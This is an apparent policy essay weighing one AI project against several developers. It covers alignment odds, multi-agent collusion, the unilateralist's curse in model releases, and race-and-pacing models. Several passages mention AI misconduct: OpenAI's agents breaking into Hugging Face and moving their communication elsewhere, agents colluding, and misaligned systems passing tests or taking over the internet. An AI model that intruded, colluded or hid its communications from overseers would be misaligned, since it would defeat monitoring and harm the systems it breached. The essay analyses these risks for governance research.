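This possibility matters most if alignment is difficult. Suppose each developer independently has a 40% chance of aligning its system. A single project then has a 40% chance of success, while the chance that at least one of five developers succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The chance that at least one of the five fails is about 99%. If alignment is easy enough that each developer has a 95% chance, a single project will probably succeed anyway, and more attempts add little.

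Which of these chances matters depends on whether a successful developer can help the others before one of their failures does irreversible harm. Strong defense gives that developer more time. If peers could contain 90% of the failures in the difficult case, five developers would face about a 27% chance of an uncontained disaster, compared with 60% for a single project that nobody could contain. But the 90% figure is harder to believe in this case, because on average only two of the five developers would have an aligned system to help with.

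The successful developer also has to share what it knows, which might mean giving valuable trade secrets to its competitors. To avoid this, it could use its aligned AI to test other companies' systems, or publish convincing evidence that a common training method produces AIs that seek power. Such evidence could make every developer more careful without revealing how to build anything.

The other developers must also be able to recognize a success. Perhaps only a few hundred people could check a complicated argument that an AI is aligned, and a misaligned AI might pass the same tests as an aligned one. Most companies could defer to a government institute that had checked the evidence, just as people who can't evaluate a drug trial rely on a regulator. But they might not adopt the method if it made their models slower or less capable.

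A single project could try to get the same benefit by funding several teams that use different methods. It would own all the results, so secrecy between companies would no longer be a problem. But the teams would have to be really different, and a director who hires everyone and approves every plan may not want to pay for approaches that look unpromising.

Some proposals try to keep the variety while organizing the work internationally. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, suggests a network of nonprofit labs that would collaborate on defending against rogue AI. He wants several labs partly to avoid a single point of failure. The labs could share safety research while remaining separate enough to notice each other's mistakes.

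A paper in *PNAS Nexus*, summarized by King's College London, goes further and proposes a variety of AI systems with different goals and values. It argues on mathematical grounds that nobody can guarantee the perfect alignment of a generally intelligent AI. It concludes that no system should dominate and that the others should counterbalance any that misbehaves. If this is right, it is a reason not to trust one system completely. But it also means that every system could be misaligned, and systems with different goals might still find it useful to cooperate against people.

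### Harm from many systems interacting

Another limitation of the urn is that it treats each ball as safe or dangerous by itself. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) considers groups of AI agents that can do things none of their members could do alone. It calls one possible result "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of more limited agents that pass work to one another.

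In their example, one agent manages the writing of a financial report. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze them. A group of agents could develop a dangerous ability in much the same way. Testing each agent separately might miss it, and there might be no single moment when anyone could say that AGI had arrived.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are also concerned about agents that collude or fail to coordinate. Agents can collude without communicating directly. For example, pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by reacting to the market. When many agents contribute to a harmful result, it can also be hard to tell which agents or owners were responsible.

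These risks suggest that more systems can mean more danger, but they don't depend much on the number of developers. One company can run a million agents, as the OpenAI incident shows on a smaller scale, and its customers' agents can trade with one another even if they all use the same model. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of a single model may work together more easily, which would make them more productive and presumably better at colluding.

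One advantage of a single developer is that it could see the records of all its agents and trace a harmful decision from one to the next. With several developers, each company might see only part of the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose handling this with shared rules for the markets where agents operate. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, its actions would be recorded in a log that nobody could alter, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if the agents' behavior became dangerous. Agents might also have to put up a deposit, which they would lose if they acted maliciously.

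They even suggest that a market of many agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe messages between agents more easily than what happens inside one system. This seems plausible as long as people can understand the messages and the agents can't move their conversations elsewhere, though OpenAI's agents did find another place to communicate.

The proposal relies on several layers of protection, including market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. Tomašev and colleagues think the layers would be strong enough together if their failures were largely uncorrelated. If four layers each independently missed 10% of dangerous behavior, one case in 10,000 would get past all of them. If they all missed the same 10%, the last three would add nothing. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the layers rely on the same AI model,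 even if different companies operate them.

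## Release decisions that one developer can take alone

Suppose five developers have each built a similar model that does what its developer intended. Four decide that releasing such a model would do more harm than good, but the fifth disagrees and releases its own. Even if the other four were right, their caution has prevented very little harm.

When any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, they will take it too often, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and the temperature drops by almost one degree. A real case is the introduction of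 wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting a few rabbits to do little harm. Rabbits became one of the country's most hated pests.

As an argument for centralizing AI, it runs:

Premise 1: Several developers can each release a dangerous model without the others' consent.

Premise 2: Each developer's estimate of whether a release would do more good than harm contains some error, and the errors differ.

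Premise 3: Each developer releases its model if its own estimate is favorable.

Premise 4: A mistaken release does serious harm that nobody can undo.

Conclusion: Harmful releases will happen too often unless one body decides.

### A model of mistaken releases

Bostrom and his co-authors give a simple model of the curse. An action has a true value, V, which is the same whoever takes it. Each of N actors wants to act only if V is positive, but sees only an estimate, which is V plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, and V is negative, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead by mistake is

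1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose releasing a model has a true value of −1, and each developer estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error whose mean is 0 and standard deviation is 1. A developer will favor release only if its error exceeds +1, which has a 16% chance. With five developers, the chance that at least one favors release is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If any one of them can release the model alone, the expected loss is 0.58 with five developers and 0.16 with one.

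The chance that at least one developer wrongly releases a model grows with the number of developers, much as it does for independent alignment failures. But a wrong release is an error of judgment about a finished model, so developers can reduce the risk by talking to each other.

If the release would do good, having several developers helps. With a true value of +1, one developer would wrongly hold the model back 16% of the time, but five would almost never all hold it back.

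The 58% figure assumes the errors are independent. If all five developers relied on the same government test and drew the same conclusion from it, they would act like one developer, and the chance of a mistaken release would fall back to 16%. But developers make money from releases, which probably makes them too optimistic. If each one overestimated the value by 0.5 on average, the chance of a mistaken release would rise to 84% with five developers and 31% with one.

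### When defense absorbs most of the harm

Strong defense makes a bad release less harmful, but it also makes the release decision easier to get wrong, because a smaller error can make the release look beneficial. Suppose the release in the example has benefits worth 0.2 and does 1.2 of harm, for a total of −1. If defenders become able to prevent two-thirds of the harm, 0.4 remains, and the total rises to −0.2.

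An error of only +0.2 is now enough for a developer to favor the release, and the chance that at least one of five developers favors it is 93%. But the loss from a mistaken release is a fifth as large, so the expected loss with five developers falls from 0.58 to 0.19. With one developer, it falls from 0.16 to 0.08. Leaving the decision to one developer instead of five therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.10, compared with 0.42 before defense improved.

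The unilateralist's curse is weaker because less is at stake, but it persists because the developers still disagree and the most optimistic one still decides whether a release happens.

This calculation assumes that the developers' errors stay the same size. If they disagreed mainly about the harm, better defense would probably shrink their errors too. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the five would again have a 58% chance of a mistaken release, but the expected loss would be only 0.12.

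Partial defense could even make things worse, if the extra mistaken releases it encourages outweigh the reduction in damage. A release with a value of −2 is so clearly bad that there is only an 11% chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead, and the expected loss is 0.22. If defenders halve the damage and the developers' errors stay the same, the chance rises to 58% and the expected loss to 0.58.

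Even better defense can reverse the argument for a single decider. If defenders reduce the harm in the first example to 0.1, the release is worth +0.1 and should go ahead. With five independent developers, there is a 98% chance that at least one releases, while a single decider would wrongly refuse 46% of the time.

The Chinese developer Z.ai has adopted similar reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it published with the safety group Concordia AI, treats a society's resilience as the amount of risk it can safely absorb. The same model could then be acceptable to release in a well-defended society but not in a fragile one. This seems right, although a developer that wants to release its models has a reason to overestimate society's resilience.

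### Who decides and who builds

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become more reluctant to do so, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to achieve this.

One remedy is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. They may still disagree, as well-informed people often do, and sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous to share. For example, developers can't safely circulate instructions for making a virus to discuss whether a model should be allowed to provide them.

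Each actor can also allow for the curse by requiring a more favorable estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, two actors should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 rather than zero, and four should each require at least 1. If the action's true value is −1, this would cut the chance that at least one of four actors mistakenly goes ahead from about 50% to 9%.

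The third is for each actor to follow the group's decision while keeping their own beliefs. The actors could hold a majority vote, follow an existing law, or let one person decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, though Bostrom and his co-authors don't expect people to adopt it. If the actors can't communicate, each could imagine how a vote would go and follow the result.

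In the worked example, the remedies would have these effects:

| Who decides | Chance of release, value −1 | Expected loss | Chance of release, value −0.2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five developers | 58% | 0.58 | 93% | 0.19 |
| One authorized decider | 16% | 0.16 | 42% | 0.08 |
| Majority vote of the five | 3% | 0.03 | 35% | 0.07 |
| All five, averaging their estimates | 1% | 0.01 | 33% | 0.07 |

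These remedies all change who decides about a release, and none requires the developers to merge. The curse is therefore a reason to centralize release decisions, but it doesn't justify having a single project build the models.

A single project might make worse decisions than separate developers that vote, because a vote combines five judgments. The project could poll its own staff, but people who trained the same model together probably share many hopes and blind spots. An employee could also still act unilaterally, since anyone with access to the weights might leak them.

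Scientists have made this kind of decision jointly without merging their laboratories. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. AI developers have far more money at stake, so they may find it harder to keep such an agreement voluntarily.

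It also matters who gets a vote. Bostrom and his co-authors note that counting only those able to act can skew the result, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who decided not to build frontier AI, as well as the public, who would bear most of the harm. Voting also helps less if the voters all share a bias. When all five developers overestimate the value of a release by 0.5, a majority wrongly approves it 17% of the time, compared with 3% when they are unbiased. An outside body might judge better than the developers if it has the necessary expertise.

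### Whether careful actors escape the curse

The main theoretical objection is that the unilateralist's curse affects only people who act naively on their own estimates. A rational developer would notice that its decision matters only if nobody else releases a similar model. In that case, the others have probably all seen reasons for caution, and the developer should take that as evidence against its own view.

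This reasoning can't lead every developer to refuse every time. If it did, the others' refusals would be no evidence of what they had seen, and a developer with a favorable estimate should trust that estimate. Rational actors who can't communicate may therefore act on a favorable estimate only some of the time.

Suppose a model is as likely to be good to release as bad, mistakes in either direction are equally costly, and any of five developers can release it alone. Each gets a signal that is right 75% of the time. If they naively follow their signals, they will release 76% of bad models. If they are perfectly rational, each will act on a favorable signal only about 43% of the time, and together they will release 43% of bad models and 86% of good ones. If they decide by majority vote instead, they will release 10% of bad models and 90% of good ones. Rationality therefore weakens the unilateralist's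 curse considerably, but even perfectly rational developers would do better to decide together.

Real people may be less rational than this. In *It Only Takes One* (2024), Lewis and colleagues studied the psychology of unilateral decisions, partly through a game. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt that game, their fifth experiment, as a computer simulation.

A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately receives a hint that points to one box and is told the chance that the hint is correct, which ranges from 51% to 100%. The group opens box A unless someone imposes box B, which any player can do without the others' agreement. The more players there are, the more certain each should be that the prize is in box B before imposing it, because someone is more likely to have received a strong but misleading hint.

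The players hardly adjusted to group size. The best threshold for imposing box B is a hint reliability of about 75% for three players, 83% for five and 97% for fifty. In the formulas that Baldava fitted to the experimental data, the average player imposes box B once the hint is about 76% reliable, and each additional group member raises this threshold by only 0.025 percentage points. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar made players somewhat more cautious, adding 4.4 points to the threshold.

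People's intuitions seem tolerable in a small group but terrible in a large one. If the prize is in box A and everyone uses the average threshold, a group of five will wrongly open box B about 27% of the time, compared with 14% at the best threshold. For a group of fifty, the figures are about 94% and 6%.

This is useful evidence, but companies deciding whether to release AI models differ from people playing for a dollar. They have review boards, lawyers and time to think, and they can see what their competitors have done. They also have much larger incentives to go ahead. Lewis and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, limiting how many people can impose a decision. A merger would do this, but so would a rule requiring developers to get permission before releasing certain models.

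### Mavericks and institutions

Another objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that the world might not have been better off if everyone in the past had followed their principle. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), acknowledges that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The principle might also have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, since most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak.

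*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection more strongly. It adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others to the list, and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, so a general principle of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress. The essay accepts that caution is warranted in fields such as weapons technology, but treats well-meaning people acting alone as a minor part of the danger there.

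The examples of Schindler and Tubman don't fit the model, because their opponents were hardly well-meaning actors with a different estimate of the common good. People may also remember successes more easily than failures. But the objection doesn't depend on these examples, and it is probably right about ordinary science and business, where a failed idea usually hurts only a few people.

One reply to the essay is that acting alone works well until somebody can do irreversible damage to the whole world. If so, the historical record is a better guide in a defense-favoring world, where more mistakes are survivable, as they usually were in the past. Strong defense therefore makes the objection based on that record more convincing and the curse less harmful.

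*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions often handle the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for further testing, even if a computer model predicts side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Markets similarly depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless.

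Armstrong thinks the curse matters most in three situations: when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, and when the technology is new. He considers future AI an example of all three. In a defense-favoring world, defenders would do some of what later trials do for a drug, and extreme disasters would be less likely. But AI would still be new, and its regulation might still be weak.

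### The opposite error

A single decision point can also prevent useful releases. If all five developers must consent to a release worth +1, and each has a 16% chance of misjudging it, they will block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors consider this the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

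The voting rule at a decision point therefore matters a lot. Under Forethought's plan for an international project, the United States could block a release on its own, but no small member could.

Withholding a model can also hurt defenders. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many technology companies, argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, because safeguards had made leading American models refuse to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

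In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example was biology, where it worries that defense will be much slower than attack. Anthropic sells closed models and many of the letter's signatories build or use open ones, so both sides have money at stake. Both could be right if open models mostly help defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology.

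A developer that withholds a model can release it later, while a mistaken release may be permanent. This is a reason to lean toward caution, but it also means that repeated reviews can bring back the unilateralist's curse even with only one decider. If the decider reviews the same harmful model five times, with an independent error each time, there is a 58% chance that it will approve the model at least once. The errors would probably be less independent in practice, but the decider should still ask for new evidence before reconsidering.

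### Published weights and hosted models

The two main ways to release a model are to publish its weights for anyone to download, or to keep the weights on the developer's own computers and let people use the model through a website or app. Tse and colleagues describe publishing weights as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't undo the publication.

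Hosting a model gives its developer more chances to correct a mistake. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Governments can also intervene, as the US government did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to a model by nationality. A consultant quoted by Fortune (2026) called the order the first of its kind.

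Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can cut off access to it. Anyone who removes the safeguards can share the altered version with people who lack the skill to remove them. If the developer later fixes a flaw, users can keep the old version.

Hosting a model isn't completely reversible either. A user might carry out a cyberattack before the developer closes the account, or use the model's answers to train another model. Bostrom and his co-authors note that a milder form of the unilateralist's curse applies to reversible actions, since undoing them takes effort and the damage may come before anyone notices. But a mistake that lasts a week is usually much less serious than a permanent one.

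For its August 2026 release of GLM-5.3, for example, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could test it first in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

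Other developers disagreed with Z.ai about the risk. Days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In late September, after Z.ai had published the weights, Anthropic called the model a major cyberattack risk in a report.

The evidence left room for honest disagreement. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on finding software flaws, the best of any model. On a harder test of exploiting them, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for the best closed model. Someone who looked only at the first result would think the model as dangerous as any in the world, but someone who looked at the second might be much less worried. Outsiders can also overestimate a model. British and American government testers found Kimi K3,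 another Chinese open model, significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

This doesn't prove that releasing GLM-5.3 was a mistake. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, which software developers can now fix, and nobody has weighed the harm against the good. But the case fits the pattern of the unilateralist's curse, because several informed parties reached different conclusions and the most optimistic one could act alone. The model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, came to show about 410,000 downloads in a month and 40 modified versions. By then, Z.ai could no longer reverse its decision, even if it came to agree with Anthropic.

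A staged release like Z.ai's lets a developer learn from a reversible step before it takes an irreversible one. It helps only if the developer waits long enough to learn something and is willing to stop. A common rule could require every developer to do this.

The first decision to release a model with a given dangerous ability matters most, because a second, similar model adds much less risk. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model's biological risk scores were close to those of open models already available from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI could reasonably conclude that holding its model back would achieve little. But Tse and colleagues warn that if every developer compares its model only with those already public, each release can look harmless while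 the total risk keeps growing.

### Decision points that stop at a border

If each country made release decisions centrally, the unilateralist's curse would still apply between countries. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that if everyone obeys national laws, the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

Release decisions made by a single developer are already a practical problem. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July that the leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The American system for reviewing models before release is voluntary and covers closed models. A policy consultant told Axios that it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models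 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

China may be starting to decide centrally which models can be released. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that Beijing is moving toward a system in which developers could freely publish basic models, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. If China and the United States each had one decider, and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken release in the worked example would be 29%. That is half the risk with five separate developers, but nearly twice the risk with a single decider.

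In its statement, Anthropic calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and acknowledges that the testing would have to be global to work. It suggests that China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, since that is in China's interest too. Merging the American developers into a single project would not replace a global agreement, because Z.ai could still publish its next model.

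## Slowing down at a dangerous capability level

Controlling releases doesn't help if building a model is itself dangerous, because a developer can lose control of a system it never meant to publish. A single project might reduce this risk by pausing work when a pause would do the most good.

Premise 1: At some level of capability, extra time for safety work prevents much more harm than it would at other levels.

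Premise 2: Left alone, developers will pass through that level quickly, because AI speeds up AI research.

Premise 3: Several competing developers cannot stop there, since each expects the others to go on.

Premise 4: A single project could stop there, and would.

Conclusion: A single project would be safer than several developers.

Pacing means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that it may be more valuable at some times than at others. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, because safety researchers would have had nothing useful to study. Today's models can do both. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment.

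Some evidence also supports Premise 2. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### Why the argument survives strong defense

The argument depends on alignment being unsolved, not on attack being easier than defense. Even in a defense-favoring world, a developer could still lose control of a misaligned system that it uses internally. If alignment were solved, the argument would fail even in a world where attack was easy, because the extra time would only be useful for preparing for misuse.

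Some popular reasons for slowing down depend on offense dominance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said developers might have to pace themselves to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". In a defense-favoring world, society has already hardened. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, which could only happen if defense lost. Strong defense doesn't remove his other main worry, that AI systems building their successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control them.

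### A model of racing and pacing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. Labs use 5% of it for safety research, choose a share for capability research, and use the rest to serve customers.

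At full speed, half the computing power goes to capability research and the period lasts 18 months. Better models make research faster, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophic failure or loss of control, if none has happened yet. It rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety researchers learn more. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the last three months, which is Premise 1 in numerical form.

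Slowing down also has a downside, because a slower lab keeps a dangerous AI system in use for longer. Delay reduces risk in this model only because safety research makes progress in the extra months. If it made none, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Labs race because the leader is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan assumes that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

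We can work out when one of three labs would accept another month of delay:

1. The lab receives its payoff a month later, which costs it r = 0.25% of the payoff's value.
2. It is also less likely to win the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here N is the number of labs, κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's lead matters, and π = 0.5 is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth. With three labs this is 2.5%, for a total cost of 2.75%.
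3. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three. By slowing down, the lab protects all of them but counts only the benefit to itself, which is a third of the total. The month must therefore be worth three times as much before the lab will accept it.

The general condition is that a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

which is about 8.3% with three labs. For comparison, the cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.39, or 139%, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^−1.39). A common rule that slows all the labs together leaves their chances of winning unchanged and counts the whole benefit, so its threshold is only 0.25%.

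| Who sets the pace | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

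With N = 1, the formula gives the same 0.25% threshold as the common rule, so in this model the case for a single project is exactly as strong as the case for a rule that binds every lab. Merging five labs into four does not help, because four labs still race as fast as they can, but merging three into two helps considerably.

One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. The risk falls by only about 27% as much as it would under a common rule.

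Gan also finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because no lab could get ahead by hurrying. Such openness is nearly the opposite of a secretive single project. But this is an ideal case, since real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

### What the numbers can't establish

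The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Gan chose the value of κ that would make three labs race at that speed. The 69 months and the 6% are results that depend on those inputs.

The common rule in the model also nearly stops progress, which then depends on a huge increase in computing power over almost six years. The rule appears to sacrifice little because the model leaves out what customers would lose by waiting for better AI. And the model assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

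Strong defense could change two of the inputs. If defenders could contain some failures, a catastrophe would be less likely at any speed. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize would also be worth less if part of its value was the power to override everyone else. When the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, three racing labs slow down on their own, and the original 75% risk falls to about 49%. A common rule still lowers the risk much further, so the argument holds, but a merger would add less.

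### Whether rivals can restrain themselves

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh are more optimistic about competitors in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and either can pause and resume at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

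Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety advances half as fast as capabilities can. If the risk of disaster while racing is constant, both firms are better off slowing capabilities to the pace of safety once that risk exceeds 5% a year. In general, the risk must exceed (1 − g) times the growth in profits from racing, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of capabilities' top speed. Even above this threshold, one firm might gain by breaking away.

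Whether competing firms slow down depends on how high the risk is. At low risk, they race. At intermediate risk, either racing or slowing down can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risk, racing no longer makes sense for the leader, because only the leader's capability creates danger and the leader can reduce it by pausing. High enough risk can therefore keep firms restrained without a merger.

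Secrecy makes slowing down harder. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by cheating.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, is less reassuring. It assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes from developing more advanced AI, not from using existing AI. A monopolist stops when the risk of continuing outweighs the extra profit. For example, if another month of development would raise its profits by 2%, it stops once that month carries a 2% risk of disaster. A firm with a rival has at least as much to gain from continuing, because it can also take the rival's customers. If it would gain 4%, it might continue until the monthly risk reached 4%.

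In this model, competing firms therefore never stop development earlier than a monopoly would, which gives some support to merging. But when each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, they may not go much further than a monopoly would. In several of Fudenberg and Koh's versions of the model, the highest and lowest possible stopping points are close together.

The outcome is much worse if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops alone may lose ground before its rival notices, so both might race forever, which makes disaster certain. Both firms also race to disaster if each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, even if neither is. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can backfire, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

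The finance researcher David Tan is the most pessimistic. His paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the "cancellation effect" covered in the earlier discussion of races, in which a catastrophe that would hit every player equally does not affect any player's decision. Tan also finds that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy AI at an expected loss, and that smaller disasters would not serve as effective warnings. This contradicts a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to their players deciding whether to start racing, while his are already in a race and expect their opponent to keep accelerating.

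The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions:

| Model | What creates the danger | How a developer can respond to rivals | What coming second is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Research at every lab | It sets one pace for the whole period | The company survives but misses the prize |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The leader getting ahead of safety | It can pause or resume at any time | Lower profits |
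| *Racing to Ruin* | The leader going further | It can stop, but never restart | Lower profits |
| Tan | Deployment of AGI | It chooses when to deploy | Almost nothing |

Tan's result depends on the winner gaining lasting dominance over everyone else. Strong defense rules that out, so this model provides the least support for centralizing in a defense-favoring world. But strong defense also weakens the reason for restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because firms that face little risk of disaster will race. Whether they slow down then depends on how much they fear disasters that defense can't contain, such as losing control of their own research.

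### The call to pace the frontier

AI executives have said they would like to slow down together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

That July, AI company staff and other researchers published an open letter saying the world lacked "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed by late September. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

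Amodei made a more specific proposal on September 12:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

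*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed slowing down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the race. Slowing everyone equally would tend to keep it ahead.

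China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's slowdown proposal. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Asking for measures to keep a rival behind makes it hard to persuade that rival that a slowdown is for everyone's safety.

Anthropic later took some steps alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, perhaps through a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times takes as a sign of competing pressure from investors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more staff to security, and found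 and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

These measures may not buy much time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how far each would delay two milestones:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
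| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

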